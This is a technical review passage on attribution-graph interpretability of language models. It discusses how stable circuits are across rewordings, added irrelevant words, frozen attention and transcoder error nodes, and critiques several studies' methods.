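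The graph for a concept and the graph for the next token can differ greatly. For toxicity in Gemma, removing the features found only in the concept graph lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features found only in the next-token graph changed the token every time and left the score at 101.8. The two effects were less separate for truthfulness, where removing the concept features lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the token in a quarter of cases. A graph of how a model represents threats may therefore leave out much of what produces the answer "yes".

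Palit and colleagues also compared graphs across 100 prompts per concept. Most of each graph varied, but the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. They call these recurring features a shared core.

Several features in the shared core look lexical, so the core may not be evidence that the model's judgment follows meaning. The two most important features for toxicity are in the first layer. One responds to insults about a person's intelligence or sanity, and the other to strong swear words and slurs. A leading feature for reasoning, which appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and no simple recall prompts, responds to phrases that offer a choice, like "formal or casual". The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but it was almost equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it probably detects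 that the text is a review.

The 100 prompts are different texts, not rewordings of one text. If many toxic prompts contain slurs, a slur detector will recur in their graphs. A random feature is also a very weak baseline, since it will usually be inactive. It would be more informative to count how often a core feature stays in the graph when someone rewords a toxic message without its slurs.

The paper also reports a Jaccard overlap of about 0.9, but this is between graphs for neighbouring layers on the same prompt, so it does not measure stability across prompts. Those graphs should share most of their features, since each one can include features from all earlier layers.

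### Adding one irrelevant word

In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) changed the wording of 900 questions on science, maths and academic subjects without changing their meaning. They added one word to the end of each question rather than paraphrasing it. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana") or an insult of varying strength. Seven models had to answer with a single token.

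Random words lowered accuracy in all seven models, although the drop was not significant in one. Gemini-2.5-Flash fell from 59.1% to 45.9% and GPT-5-nano from 64.7% to 60.3%. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant. Models rarely have to answer immediately after a word like "banana" in normal use, so the larger drops are weak evidence of how they normally behave.

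The researchers also traced attribution graphs in three small models. For each question, they measured how much each node's activity varied across the added words. They called the least variable quarter "core" nodes and the most variable quarter "variant" nodes. On the science questions, a random word raised the average activity of variant nodes from 0.051 to 0.130, and a strong insult raised it to 0.134. Core nodes became less active, but the drop was significant only for medium and strong insults.

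The paper suggests that the added words redirect computation from stable reasoning to pathways that are sensitive to wording. The evidence for this is weak, because variant nodes were selected for varying a lot, which builds in much of the difference. Activity changed by an average of 41% in core nodes, 122% in random nodes and 202% in variant nodes. Influence on the answer, which was not used to select nodes, changed by 40%, 45% and 49% respectively, so core and variant nodes hardly differed in the respect that matters for the output.

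Many variant nodes may also just represent the added word. The most active features in Shimgekar and colleagues' examples include ones for "please", "banana" and various insults, which we would expect to be active when those words are added. A better design would choose the core and variant nodes using one set of added words and test them with another, after leaving out features for the words themselves.

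### What frozen attention hides

Attribution graphs freeze the attention patterns, so they leave out why the model attended to one word and not another. This matters when the wording changes. In "I will kill you, not help you", the model has to connect "not" with "help", and in "I will help you, not kill you", it has to connect "not" with "kill". The features for all three words could be equally active in both messages, with the important difference in the attention patterns. A researcher who compared only lists of features might then find no difference. The graphs would show that some edges have different strengths, but not that the model had linked the words differently.

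The edge scores in Feldhus and colleagues' study have a similar gap. To score an edge between two positions, the researchers multiply the change in the transmitted information by the attention weight, which leaves out the effect of a change in the attention weight itself.

Birardi and Paulo froze attention when they traced graphs but let it change when they swapped entities, and they suggest that this mismatch explains some of the failed swaps. As one remedy, they propose swapping the outputs of attention heads along with the features. For two wordings with matching tokens, one could also copy the attention patterns from the first run into the second and check whether the second run then gives the first run's verdict.

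### What error nodes hide

A graph's error nodes represent whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. They can influence the answer but have no features to interpret. If rewording a prompt moves information from features into error nodes, the graphs for the two wordings overlap less, even though the model may have used the same information both times.

Two scores help to detect this. Completeness is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes, weighted by each node's influence. The replacement score is the share of influence that goes from the prompt to the answer without depending on error nodes. It is stricter than completeness because losses accumulate along a path. In a simplified example with five steps, if 90% of the influence at each step comes from features, about 59% gets through the whole path. At 84% per step, about 42%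 does.

After Friedman and Song edited a fact in a model, the median completeness on prompts about that fact fell by about 0.06 and the replacement score by about 0.3. Neither changed much on prompts about other facts. Their transcoder came from the unedited model, so a paraphrase wouldn't necessarily lower the scores as much, but unusual wording could lower them somewhat. Someone who compares wordings should report both scores for each one. If the replacement score is 0.5 for the original and 0.3 for the rewrite, a low overlap between the two circuits may come from the transcoder.

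Shimgekar and colleagues checked their transcoders by comparing the accuracy of the original and replacement models. The difference was at most 4.7 percentage points for every kind of added word. This is reassuring about the answers, but a replacement model can answer correctly while error nodes supply much of the information behind the answer.

A poor fit can also increase the number of active features. When Friedman and Song edited up to 1,000 facts into one model, the number of active features per token rose about 6.7-fold. If a rewrite kept all 100 of the original's features and added 570 others, the Jaccard overlap would be 100 / 670, or 15%. Reporting the share of original features that survived, alongside the overlap, would show that the low overlap came from added features rather than lost ones.
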